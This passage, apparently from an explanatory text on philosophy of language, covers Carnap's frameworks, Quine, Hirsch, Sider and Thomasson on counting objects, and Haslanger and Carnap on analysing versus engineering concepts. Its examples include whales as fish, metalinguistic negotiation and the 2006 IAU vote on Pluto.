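Carnap's examples of internal questions look like ordinary English, but scholars disagree about whether a natural language can be a framework. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, argues that it can't. Carnap writes about constructing frameworks and introducing variables, which is not how anyone acquires English. Also, if English were a framework, "Which language should we use?" would be an internal question, since we can ask it in English.

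Broughton's other argument concerns analytic sentences. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had said that he didn't know whether "Everything green is extended" was analytic, because the word "analytic" was unclear. Carnap thought the unclear word was "green", since nobody has decided whether it applies to a single space-time point, just as nobody has decided whether to call a cat-sized animal a mouse if it is otherwise exactly like one. Carnap concluded that we can separate analytic sentences from others only in a language with explicit rules. Since Carnap calls some sentences of the number framework analytic, Broughton infers that a framework is a formal language with its own grammar, rules of meaning and rules of evidence.

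Broughton directs these arguments at Eklund, who replies that he never claimed frameworks had to be natural languages, only that they are languages of some kind. In an earlier paper, Eklund used the example "The tomato is a fruit". Two people may disagree about whether this sentence is true in English, or about whether a slightly different English in which it was true would be more useful. If they agree about both and still ask whether the tomato is really a fruit, independently of any language, he thinks they are confused. He now makes the same point with a formula from a constructed language, so the point doesn't depend on English.

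Broughton and Eklund both reject the more dramatic view that the truth of a claim is relative to a framework in the way some people think morality is relative to a culture. Choosing a language without number words only changes which sentences we can use and which of them are true, and does not make the numbers go away. Their remaining disagreement affects how to apply the test. If Broughton is right, two people arguing in everyday English may not have a framework yet, because nobody has fixed the rules. In that case, they should try to write down the rules they are using before they conclude that their answers follow from different rules.

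### The parallel postulate

Geometry is a clear case where people have written down the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap, who had studied different geometries in his doctoral dissertation, used them as a model for choosing between systems of logic. The usual modern form of the parallel postulate is that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive the postulate from Euclid's other axioms.

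In Euclidean geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to it. In the early nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky separately developed what we now call hyperbolic geometry, in which there is more than one. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. In pure geometry, then, the number of parallels depends on the axioms, and the question of which number is correct is incomplete unless it specifies a set of axioms or a space to describe.

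But whether the parallel postulate follows from Euclid's other axioms is a substantive question, and the answer is no. The mathematicians who looked for a proof were wrong to think it did, and choosing a different geometry would not have made them right.

The postulate also raises an empirical question once physicists decide what to count as a straight line, such as the path of a light ray in empty space. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclidean geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry, so in principle physicists can test which geometry fits by measuring a large triangle of light rays. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, space near a massive body is not Euclidean. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun bends passing starlight, and their results supported his prediction. In his theory, about half of the bending comes from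 the curvature of space.

Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that physicists could always keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that light doesn't travel in straight lines or that forces distort their measuring rods. He expected them to keep it because it is the simplest geometry. After Einstein they mostly preferred a more complicated geometry because it made physics as a whole simpler. Part of the physical question, what to count as straight, is therefore a matter of choice. Once physicists have made that choice, they have to find out how light and measuring rods behave.

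### Three objects or seven

Mathematicians no longer argue about which geometry is correct in the abstract, but philosophers still argue about what to count as an object. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Hilary Putnam imagines a very small world containing three simple objects, A, B and C. One person says this world contains three objects. Another follows the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, who held that any objects, however scattered, together make up a further object. She counts seven: A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C.

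Each simple object can be in a combination or out of it, so three objects give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 selections. One of these is empty, which leaves seven combinations. In general, n simple objects give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Putnam concludes that neither three nor seven is the correct count independently of how we choose to use "object" and "exist".

#### Hirsch's test

Eli Hirsch proposes a test for whether such a dispute is verbal. As Chalmers paraphrases it, we imagine that each party lives in a community where everyone talks the way that party does. The dispute is verbal if both parties, interpreting the two languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in his or her own language. To apply the test, we look for a way to translate what each party says into something the other accepts.

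| What the person who counts seven says | What the person who counts three can say |
|---|---|
| There is an object made up of A and B. | There is A, and there is B. |
| Some object is partly red and partly black. | One object is red and another is black. |
| There are seven objects. | There are seven ways to pick one or more objects. |
| There are three objects with no smaller parts. | There are three objects. |

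Given the translations, the two people seem to expect to find the same things, so Hirsch regards this sort of dispute as verbal. He also relies on a principle of charity, under which we should interpret a community so that most of what its members carefully say is true. If the two people want to know what to say in English, he would tell them to follow ordinary speakers, who talk about tables but not about an object made of someone's nose and a distant tower.

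The translations work only because every combination in Putnam's world consists of simple objects. If matter could be divided into smaller parts forever, the person who counts only simple objects would have nothing to translate the other's claims into. Numbers pose a different problem, because someone who believes only in physical things has no obvious translation for "There are infinitely many primes", especially if there are only finitely many physical things. Eklund's earlier paper *Carnap's Metaontology* points out that Hirsch, unlike Carnap, does not extend his view to the dispute over whether numbers exist.

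Chalmers objects that the test also misses some ordinary verbal disputes. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false but believed it. One says she didn't lie. The other says she did, because he hasn't thought carefully about what "lie" means, though he would change his mind on reflection. Both use the word for the same concept, so his claim would still be false in a community of people who talk as he does. Hirsch's test would therefore count the dispute as non-verbal, although the two agree about what Sue said and believed.

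#### Sider's reply

Theodore Sider accepts that we can translate between the two ways of counting, but denies that this makes them equally good. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he calls a question non-substantive if it contains a word whose candidate meanings give different answers and none of those meanings matches the structure of the world better than the rest. Whether the pope is a bachelor is one such question.

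In the counting case, we can give "there is" a meaning that covers only simple objects or one that also covers combinations. The first gives the answer three and the second gives seven, so whether the question is substantive depends on whether one meaning matches the world's structure better. Sider thinks one does, so he considers the question substantive. If ordinary English doesn't use that meaning, he suggests that philosophers can agree to speak a special language, "Ontologese", in which they stipulate that "there is" has the best-matching meaning. Appealing to how ordinary speakers talk would then no longer help Hirsch.

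Sider's main reason is that we should look for the world's structure in the concepts that our best theories cannot do without, and those theories all use some version of "there is". But the person who counts three and the person who counts seven both use "there is" with the same logical rules. The success of science may show that we need a phrase with those rules, but not which of the two meanings is best. Sider himself defended counting every combination in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001), but only the simple objects in *Against Parthood* (2013). His change of mind illustrates how hard it is to find evidence for a correct answer, though it doesn't prove that there is none.

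#### Thomasson's easy answers

Amie Thomasson thinks that both sides make existence questions too hard. In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015), she argues that we can answer them by combining the rules for using a word with ordinary facts. A typical question, from Turner's *Metaontology*, is whether there are any tables, or only particles arranged in a table-like pattern. On Thomasson's view, anyone who knows how to use "table" knows that particles arranged in the right way are enough for there to be a table. Similarly, if there are five books on the shelf, the number of books is five, so there is a number.

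"Object" is different because, in its most general use, it has no rule for when it applies. Thomasson would therefore ask what we are counting. Putnam's world contains three simple objects. If "sum" applies wherever there are two or more things, it also contains four sums. Without a more specific word than "object", the original question has no answer.

A common objection is that adopting a rule can't bring something into existence. Thomasson can reply that the rule only determines when a word applies, and that there were mountains before anyone had a word for them. But some rules assume too much, such as one that introduces the word "drencher" by saying that whenever it rains, there is an invisible being who caused the rain. Rain alone gives us no reason to accept that rule. An easy argument works only if applying the new word requires nothing beyond the facts we started with, and Sider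 would deny that sums meet this condition.

The table shows how each approach applies to the counting case.

| Approach | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carnap | Internal once we choose a language; otherwise practical | Three in one language and seven in the other |
| Hirsch | Verbal | Both speak truly in their own languages |
| Sider | Substantive | At most one answer is right in Ontologese |
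| Thomasson | Incomplete | Three simple objects, and four sums if the rules for "sum" allow them |

### Quine's objection

Carnap's approach assumes we can distinguish adopting a language from making a claim in it. Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, attacks this assumption in two stages. He first distinguishes category questions from subclass questions. Suppose a language reserves the letters m and n for numbers. "Are there numbers?" is then a category question, because it asks about everything those letters can stand for. "Are there primes above a hundred?" is a subclass question, because it asks about only some of those things. Quine thinks Carnap's external questions are category questions that people ask before adopting the language.

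But a language can use the same letters for numbers, physical objects and everything else. "Are there numbers?" then becomes a subclass question, like "Are there black swans?", though nothing about numbers has changed. A mathematics textbook may similarly reserve p and q for real numbers between 0 and 1 just to save space. Quine argues that even Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which sorts entities into levels, can be written with a single style of variable. He concludes that a distinction that depends on notation can't have much philosophical importance.

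He then suggests that Carnap could rely on the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences instead of this one. An analytic sentence is true by the rules of the language, while the truth of a synthetic one also depends on the world. "There are numbers" would be analytic and "There are black swans" synthetic. But Quine rejects the analytic-synthetic distinction too. His *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) considers defining an analytic sentence as one whose denial contradicts itself, but objects that "contradicts itself", in the broad sense this definition needs, is just as unclear as "analytic".

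Quine concludes that questions about what exists differ only in degree from questions in natural science. On his view, we test our theories together against experience, and claims about numbers are further from observation than the central principles of physics. He agrees with Carnap that we choose a framework because it is convenient, but only if we say the same about every scientific hypothesis.

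Some philosophers have defended Carnap. Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Eklund thinks that someone could reject the analytic–synthetic distinction and still accept that deciding to speak a language differs from accepting a claim made in it. For example, a physicist can decide to use real-number coordinates without accepting any particular claim about where a planet is.

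Two essays in a 2023 collection edited by Sean Morris also discuss Quine's objection. *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories* argues that Quine was right to treat external questions as category questions but wrong to think that category questions asked within a language always have trivial, analytic answers. The language of observable things may be an exception, because we can infer that there are things from the fact that there is paper on the desk, but we know about the paper by looking. *Carnap and Quine on the Status of Ontology* argues that the dispute does not depend on analyticity alone, although Carnap and Quine both thought it did.

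Eklund's defence seems enough to preserve the practical test. We can ask whether someone is recommending a language or making a claim in one, even if there are borderline cases. But the test doesn't settle whether a language's usefulness is evidence that the things it describes exist. Quine thinks we should believe in numbers if our best scientific theory requires them, while Carnap would say only that we have a good reason to use number language. Someone who sides with Quine can therefore accept that physicists adopted real numbers for convenience and still regard the existence of numbers as a substantive question. Carnap did think he and Quine agreed on one practical matter, and he quotes Quine's advice to approach the choice of a language with "tolerance and an experimental spirit".

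### Signs that a question is relative to a framework

Several signs suggest that an answer depends on a framework, though none is conclusive. One is that each side can derive its answer from its own rules in a few steps. The person who counts seven needs only the rule about combinations and some arithmetic. But a short derivation can miss the question. "Five is a number, so there are numbers" does not address what most philosophers of mathematics are asking. A question can also be hard to answer even when a framework's rules are relevant. Whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes is a very hard question, but it is still internal to arithmetic.

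A dispute is also suspect if the parties can't describe any evidence that both would accept. They should try to describe some before they look for more arguments. But their failure may only reflect what people know at the time. Democritus had no way to confirm that matter was made of atoms, and Karen Bennett thinks that some questions about what exists may have answers that we have little hope of finding.

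Good translations in both directions suggest that the parties describe the same facts in different languages, but a translation can hide a disagreement. Suppose someone believes that the world began five minutes ago. He translates our sentence "Dinosaurs once lived here" as "There are bones here like those that dinosaurs would have left". His sentence fits everything we can dig up today, but it would be true even if dinosaurs had never existed. The translations have to match in every possible situation, not just in those the parties have observed. Even then, Sider would say that one language may describe the world's structure better.

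The reasons people give may also reveal that they are choosing a framework. If they mention only simplicity or convenience, they may be recommending a way of speaking. But scientists also prefer simpler hypotheses when trying to find out what is true, which is why Quine wouldn't let Carnap treat convenience as a mark of choice. It helps to ask what the speaker would do if the simpler option made a false prediction. A physicist would normally give up a simple hypothesis about a planet's orbit, but she could keep her coordinates and use them to describe the orbit correctly.

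Perhaps the quickest check is to add the name of the framework to the question. People who know the subject agree on how many parallels there are "in Euclidean geometry" or "in hyperbolic geometry". But we can make almost any disagreement disappear this way. Eighteenth-century chemists could all agree that, according to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston. They still disagreed about what happens when something burns, and that disagreement was substantive: metals get heavier when heated in air, which counted against the theory. So we also have to ask whether the frameworks are meant to describe the same thing. Two geometries can both be part of mathematics, but they conflict when physicists use them, with the same rule for what counts as a straight line, to describe the space around the sun.

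## Telling the analysis of a concept from a proposal to change it

Someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may be asking about the concept we already have or the one we ought to have. In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) distinguishes three projects that such a question can belong to. In a conceptual project, we try to find out what our concept of knowledge is. In a descriptive project, we try to find out what kind of thing, if any, we have been picking out with the word "knowledge", whatever we believed about it. In an ameliorative project, we ask why we need such a concept and which one would best meet that need. The first two are forms of conceptual analysis, and the third is conceptual engineering.

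All three projects can end with a sentence that begins "Knowledge is", so a reader has to look at the evidence as well as the conclusion to tell which one an author was pursuing.

### What counts as evidence for each project

Haslanger uses the example of being tardy at school. Her son Isaac's school district counted a student as tardy if he reached his homeroom after the 8:25 bell. On Wednesdays, though, Isaac's teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so Isaac assured his mother that nobody was ever tardy on Wednesdays.

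Someone with a conceptual project would ask people when a student is tardy, and would probably hear the official rule. Haslanger calls this public, explicit concept the manifest concept, and the one people actually apply the operative concept. In Isaac's classroom, the operative concept was different on Wednesdays. A descriptive project would collect cases of tardiness and look for what they have in common. The result may depend on whether the cases come from the rulebook or the attendance sheets. An ameliorative project would ask why schools record lateness at all. If the point is to stop students missing lessons, there is little reason to punish a girl who arrives two minutes after the bell while her classmates are still hanging up their coats.

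| Project | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: what is our concept of X? | How competent speakers classify real and imagined cases, and which principles they accept | Another concept would be more useful |
| Descriptive: what do we pick out with "X"? | What the clearest cases turn out to have in common | Most speakers believe the cases have something else in common |
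| Ameliorative: what should we mean by "X"? | What the concept is for, and how well each candidate would serve that purpose | A candidate classifies some familiar case in a new way |

An argument goes wrong when it uses evidence about what people have in mind when they use a word to support a conclusion about the thing itself. For example, people used words for water for thousands of years without knowing about hydrogen. That is a reason to think "H₂O" doesn't describe what they had in mind, but it doesn't show that they were drinking something other than H₂O.

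Readers can easily mistake Haslanger's definitions of gender and race for analyses of the ordinary concepts. She defines both in terms of social position, privilege and subordination, and accepts that on her definitions a just society would contain no men or women. She offers these definitions for their political and theoretical advantages, so the objection that a just society obviously would contain men and women works only against an analysis of the ordinary concept. Katharine Jenkins argued in 2016 that Haslanger's definition of "woman" leaves out some trans women. This objection is more damaging because feminists have reason to include them, so it counts against the definition as a proposal.

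The critic still has some excuse. Haslanger warned, in the paper that first set out the three projects, that nobody can keep them entirely distinct. She has also argued that social theory can discover what "race" and "gender" already pick out, and that we should consider what they ought to pick out. She later called her discussion of these issues "confused and confusing". An author can claim both that a definition captures what a word already picks out and that it captures what the word ought to pick out, but each claim needs its own evidence.

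### Carnap's explication and the whale

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave conceptual engineering one of its best-known methods, explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a theoretical purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. The first is to clarify which concept needs replacing, for example by saying that "fish" means the animal and not the sign of the zodiac, and by listing some clear cases. The second is to give explicit rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it.

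Carnap took the everyday concept of a fish to be roughly an animal that lives in water, so whales counted as fish. Zoologists found that these animals have little else in common. Cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and keep their gills throughout life share many more properties. Carnap called this narrower concept *piscis*, the Latin for "fish". Without the condition about gills, a sea turtle might qualify.

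He judges a new concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | How *piscis* does |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | People can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters | Trout, eels and sharks still count, but whales and crabs do not |
| Exactness | The rules are explicit and leave fewer doubtful cases | A zoologist can check for a backbone and gills |
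| Fruitfulness | The concept figures in many general laws | Nearly all these animals have a two-chambered heart, whereas a whale's heart has four chambers |
| Simplicity | The definition and the laws are simple | A few anatomical conditions are enough |

Simplicity matters least to Carnap, who uses it mainly to choose between candidates that do about equally well otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant, and the other criteria make the replacement worthwhile. Similarity doesn't require the two concepts to agree about every clear case. People once counted whales as clear cases of fish, and zoologists reclassified them anyway.

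Brun thinks Carnap asks for too much exactness. *Piscis* would be worth having even if it were just as vague as the everyday concept of fish, because its main advantage is drawing the line in a better place. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one, though he insists that its rules be unambiguous and free of contradiction.

Carnap's zoologists discovered that whales are warm-blooded, breathe air and suckle their young, and they chose to stop using "fish" for such animals. A lungfish is more closely related to a human being than to a trout, so biologists who want every group to consist of one ancestor and all its descendants no longer recognize fish as a group. These later biologists changed the classification because they wanted it to serve a different purpose, not because the earlier zoologists were wrong about gills.

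A New York jury had to separate these questions in 1818. State law required merchants to have "fish oil" inspected, and a dealer named Samuel Judd refused to pay the fee for whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill testified that whales are not fish. The jury still found for the inspector, and the legislature soon changed the law to exclude whale oil. A juror could have accepted everything Mitchill said about whale anatomy and still sided with the inspector, because the jury had to decide what "fish oil" meant in the statute, and it was up to the legislature to decide what the statute ought to cover.

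### Whether a new concept changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He argued that a scientific replacement doesn't help someone who is puzzled by an ordinary concept, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many things. But a biologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a microtome, a machine made for the purpose, and nobody complains that she has evaded the problem of using her pocketknife correctly. Likewise, if a concept causes trouble in some kind of work, we can learn to use it more carefully or replace it with a better one.

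This is a good reply if the new concept does the job people wanted the old one for. Brun gives the example of berries. In botany, aubergines and bananas are berries, but strawberries and blackberries are not. This concept suits a botanist studying how fruits develop, but not a cook who wants berries for a tart. Brun recommends deciding in advance which differences from the old concept are acceptable for the purpose at hand. He also concedes that Strawson is right when the old concept is the subject of the inquiry. For example, adopting a better concept of blame won't show us how people ordinarily think about blame.

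Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a topic can stay the same while the meaning of a word changes, because topics are less fine-grained than meanings. For example, many countries have changed their laws so that "marriage" covers same-sex couples. We can still say that a politician in 1950 and one today both spoke about marriage, and even that they said the same thing about it.

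Cappelen's answer shows that not every change of meaning changes the subject, but our ordinary reports of what someone is talking about are too lenient to show that a new concept answers an old question. Suppose a philosopher defines "free will" as the ability to do what one wants and proves that most people have it. Everyone would say that her topic was free will, but her proof does not address a reader's worry that nobody deserves punishment in a deterministic world. We can check for this problem by stating the original worry without the contested word and asking whether the new result addresses it.

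Cappelen also doubts that conceptual engineers can do much to change meanings. Like other semantic externalists, he thinks a word's meaning depends partly on its history, on experts and on how the community uses it. Nobody fully understands how these factors combine, and no individual controls them. He still thinks we should try to improve our concepts, but without much confidence that we will succeed.

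Lack of control over what words mean is a serious problem for someone who wants everyone to use "woman" or "freedom" differently. It is less serious for an author who defines a term for the length of a book, or for an institution whose members have agreed to follow its definitions. It doesn't affect whether a concept would be better if people adopted it. So someone assessing a proposal should ask both whether the change would be an improvement and who would have to change their usage.

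### Arguing about a word without mentioning it

Proposals are hardest to recognize when speakers don't announce them, which Plunkett and Sundell think is common. In what they call a metalinguistic negotiation, people recommend a way of using a word by using it that way.

Plunkett and Sundell build on an observation by the linguist Chris Barker. A guest at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and her host says, "Around here, Feynman is tall." The guest can already see Feynman standing in front of them, so she learns nothing about his height, but she learns something about the local use of "tall". Plunkett and Sundell extend this to two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't. There may be no existing standard for them to report, so they are probably negotiating one. The result matters because cooks who agree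 that a dish is "spicy" tend to stop adding spice.

Two speakers can also mean different things by a word whose meaning, unlike that of "spicy", doesn't depend on context. Plunkett and Sundell discuss an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides knew how fast he ran and which races he won. If one speaker regularly applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, even when they agree on all such facts, that is some evidence that they mean different things by the word.

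Plunkett and Sundell argue that such speakers can disagree even though both may be saying something true, because what they convey can conflict. They give an example from chemistry. One person says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another says, "No, there are two." On a well-known theory of number words, "there is one" strictly means "there is at least one", so both sentences are true. But the first speaker believes and conveys that there is exactly one, which is false. In the Secretariat case, the speakers convey conflicting views about how to use "athlete".

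The argument over waterboarding shows why a disagreement about a definition can be worth having. The United Nations defines torture partly in terms of severe suffering, while the United States Justice Department once required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a major body function. Two people using different definitions might agree about what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether to call it torture. The definition a court or government adopts can affect what interrogators may do.

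Philosophers have sometimes overlooked the possibility that a disagreement is about which concept to use. In 1952 R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who meets islanders who call it good to collect scalps. Hare thought that the missionary and the islanders disagree, and inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reply that this inference fails if the disagreement could instead be about which concept should guide people's actions. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they point out that they can show Hare's argument needs more support without proving that a particular dispute is a negotiation over which concept to use.

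Cappelen objects that the speakers would say they are arguing about torture, not about the word "torture". In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), Plunkett and Sundell accept that many speakers might strongly resist their analysis. But they had already argued that ordinary speakers can't be expected to know whether a disagreement comes from the literal meanings of their words or from what the speakers use them to convey. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, they add that speakers often care less about the word than about other issues, and may disagree about those too. For example, people who argue about the word "torture" may mainly want to decide how to treat prisoners.

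These replies explain why speakers might describe their dispute badly, but the analysis still implies that two people who think they mean the same thing by "torture" have misunderstood each other. They may instead both be deferring to the law, and one of them may be wrong about it. Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations*, argues that such negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell claim. The chili is a convincing example because it is hard to see what else the cooks could be disagreeing about. The torture dispute could be a negotiation over the word or a disagreement about the law, depending on the speakers.

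Asking speakers what would change their minds is more helpful than asking whether they are arguing about a word, which is a poor test. Suppose the dispute is over whether waterboarding is torture. If a speaker would change his mind after reading the text of a treaty, he is arguing about what "torture" already means. If he would change it on learning that prisoners suffer lasting harm, he is arguing about waterboarding. If neither would move him, and he says that a narrow definition would let cruel interrogators go unpunished, he is proposing how the word should be used. The two sides may give different answers, and *Contested metalinguistic negotiation* (2023) considers cases in which speakers disagree about the status of their own disagreement.

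### The vote on Pluto

Ann and Ben's argument about Pluto had a real counterpart. During the 1990s, astronomers found many other icy bodies beyond Neptune. In 2005 they announced 2003 UB313, now called Eris, which they then thought was slightly larger than Pluto. This made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) took up the question of how to define "planet" at its meeting in Prague in August 2006. Schilling reports in *Planets and Dwarf Planets* that a draft definition published on 16 August would have counted Pluto, Ceres, Eris and Pluto's companion Charon as planets, for a total of twelve. On 24 August, members passed a different definition, which the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences summarizes in three conditions: a planet orbits the Sun, is round because of its own gravity, and has cleared the zone around its orbit. Eight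 bodies qualify. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its zone with many other bodies, so the IAU reclassified it as a "dwarf planet".

The choice of definition reduced the number of planets from twelve to eight between 16 and 24 August, without requiring any new discovery about Pluto. Astronomers still needed measurements to apply either definition.

| Question | Kind | How to answer it |
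|---|---|---|
| Is Ceres round? | Astronomy | Measure it. Recently published results on its shape made it a dwarf planet. |
| How much other material shares Pluto's orbital zone? | Astronomy | Survey the region and estimate the masses. |
| Must a planet have cleared its zone? | Choice | Members said yes in Resolution 5A, by a large majority that nobody counted. |
| Is a dwarf planet a kind of planet? | Choice | Members rejected Resolution 5B, which would have called the eight "classical planets". |
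| Should Pluto-like bodies be called "plutonian objects"? | Choice | Members rejected Resolution 6B by 186 votes to 183. |

Resolution 6A combined both kinds of question. It calls Pluto a dwarf planet "by the above definition" and makes it the prototype of a new category of bodies beyond Neptune (IAU 2006). Once members had passed the definition, they could no longer decide whether Pluto fitted it, but they could still decide whether to create the category. They voted 237 in favour and 157 against, with 17 abstentions.

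Before the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet", its president, Ron Ekers, described the procedure as open and democratic. Voting is a reasonable way to settle a shared vocabulary, though it would be a bad way to find out Pluto's mass. Critics complained that only a few hundred of the union's thousands of members took part. If they were right, the definition may not suit most astronomers, but the low turnout would not be evidence about Pluto itself.

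Astronomers had good astronomical reasons for the choice. In 2006 Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. The earth has more than a million times the mass of the rest of its zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth. Each of the eight planets dominates its zone, and none of the dwarf planets comes close. This gap is a fact, and it makes the category useful for studying how the Solar System formed. The choice also had a precedent. Astronomers called Ceres a planet after its discovery in 1801 and later reclassified it when they found many other asteroids in similar orbits.

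The definition does less well by some of Carnap's other standards. It doesn't specify how empty a zone must be, and because it requires a planet to orbit the Sun, it excludes the planets of other stars, though astronomers already knew of about two hundred. Philip Metzger and other planetary scientists prefer a concept based on geology. A body massive enough to be round may have mountains, layers and a complicated history whatever else shares its orbit, so they would count Pluto and even large moons as planets. They can accept Soter's figures and still prefer their own concept, because they want it for a different purpose.

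### Passing off a proposal as a discovery

A headline saying scientists have found that Pluto isn't a planet is a small example of this mistake. It suggests that people who called Pluto a planet in 1990 were wrong about the Solar System, as they would have been if they had thought it was a star.

Mistaking a proposal to change a concept for an analysis of it does more damage in philosophy when it appears to refute somebody. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation is relevant to whether it is true, and concluded that metaphysics is nonsense. If he had discovered what meaning is, metaphysicians would have had to stop. But in the introduction to the 1946 edition, Ayer said that his principle was a definition, though not an entirely arbitrary one, and that other people could adopt a different one.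 A metaphysician could therefore agree that her claims are meaningless in Ayer's sense and ask why that sense should matter to her. Ayer could still give reasons for his definition, but he could no longer say he had shown that her claims are meaningless in every sense.

Authors can avoid the problem by saying whether they are analysing a concept or proposing to change it. Cohnitz says that he is explicating "verbal dispute", not describing how people ordinarily use the phrase. He accepts that his account may conflict with ordinary usage, and undertakes to show that, where it does, it works better for studying philosophical method. Readers then know that an odd-sounding example doesn't refute his account unless it also shows that his concept is less useful.

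### Rejecting a correct analysis because the concept is unhelpful

Some philosophers hold that there are no races, because the ordinary concept of race requires deep biological divisions that don't exist. We need to talk about race in order to describe discrimination, but that doesn't show that these philosophers have misdescribed the concept. We could accept their analysis and replace the concept with one that picks out social groups, as Haslanger does. To reject the analysis, we would need evidence about how people use the word "race" or what they have been picking out with it.

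Manuel Vargas separates his analysis of our concept of free will from his proposal to change it. He thinks that our ordinary concept includes commitments that don't fit well with a scientific picture of human beings. He accepts this even if it is bad for morality and law, and recommends revising the concept so that it keeps its role in deciding whom to praise and blame. A critic can accept his description and reject his proposal, or the reverse.

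The usefulness of a concept can occasionally be indirect evidence about what the concept is. People tend to keep words that help them, so an analysis that makes a common word useless may have missed something. But this evidence is weak. People used the word "witch" in accusations and trials for centuries, and the best analysis is still that it meant someone with magical powers, although nobody had any.

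### Why a choice need not be arbitrary

A choice is arbitrary if there is no reason to prefer one option to another, as is nearly true of choosing which side of the road to drive on before anyone has a car. Choosing a concept is rarely arbitrary, because people want the concept for a purpose, and whether a candidate would serve that purpose is usually a matter of fact. For example, a measure of hardness that classed diamonds as soft would be useless to a mineralogist. Carnap made the same point about external questions.

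Even abstract choices can have reasons behind them. Brun mentions two ways of explicating the number two in set theory. Ernst Zermelo identified it with {{∅}}, a set with one member, and John von Neumann with {∅, {∅}}, a set with two. The number two can't be both, but the usual arithmetic works either way, so neither man discovered what the number really is. Most mathematicians now prefer von Neumann's version because it identifies each finite number n with a set of exactly n members and extends easily to infinite numbers.

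Reasons don't always favour one concept over the others. Brun thinks there is no exact rule for weighing fruitfulness against simplicity or similarity, so informed people may reasonably prefer different concepts. Often they can use both. Fishmongers and zoologists can each have their own concept of a fish, and astronomers who study orbits and those who study rocks can each say what they mean by "planet". A community has to agree on one concept when a rule depends on it, as in a tax law or a treaty against torture. It then has to consider the people the rule will affect and the drawbacks of changing a familiar word.

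People who want different things from a concept may still disagree after they have compared all its effects. Suppose two legislators differ over the definition of "torture" because one thinks making prisoners suffer is sometimes right. They need to argue about the ethics of interrogation, since choosing a definition won't settle that disagreement.

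## How verbal questions come to look deep

A verbal question often looks deep because nobody has thought to check what the words mean. James's campers thought they were arguing about the squirrel, since each knew how he used "round" and had no reason to suspect that the others used it differently. A verbal question can also look deep because a noun seems to name something with a hidden nature, or because both sides want to claim the same prestigious word for their own view.

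### Assuming that others share our concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), the Berkeley psychologists Marti, Wu and colleagues tested how far people share their concepts of some familiar animals and politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs made up from the other nine animals. They had to say which member of each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

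People gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked again, so they weren't answering at random. But two randomly chosen people were as likely to disagree as to agree about a typical question.

The psychologists then had to work out how many different concepts of a finch lay behind the answers. A single concept for everyone would predict the answers badly. Adding concepts improves the fit, which becomes perfect when each person has a separate one, but that explanation is needlessly complicated. To balance fit against simplicity, they used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which sorts people into groups and makes a small number of groups more likely. Before the model takes any answers into account, the eleventh person has a 1 in 11 chance of starting a new group and a 6 in 11 chance of joining a group that already has six members. The answers then change these odds,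 because members of a group should answer alike, except to the extent that people are inconsistent even with themselves.

With up to 100 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. A sample this small will miss rare concepts, so the psychologists borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species their samples have missed. In its basic form, the formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 10 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 14. A refined version gave estimates of up to about 50 concepts for a single word.

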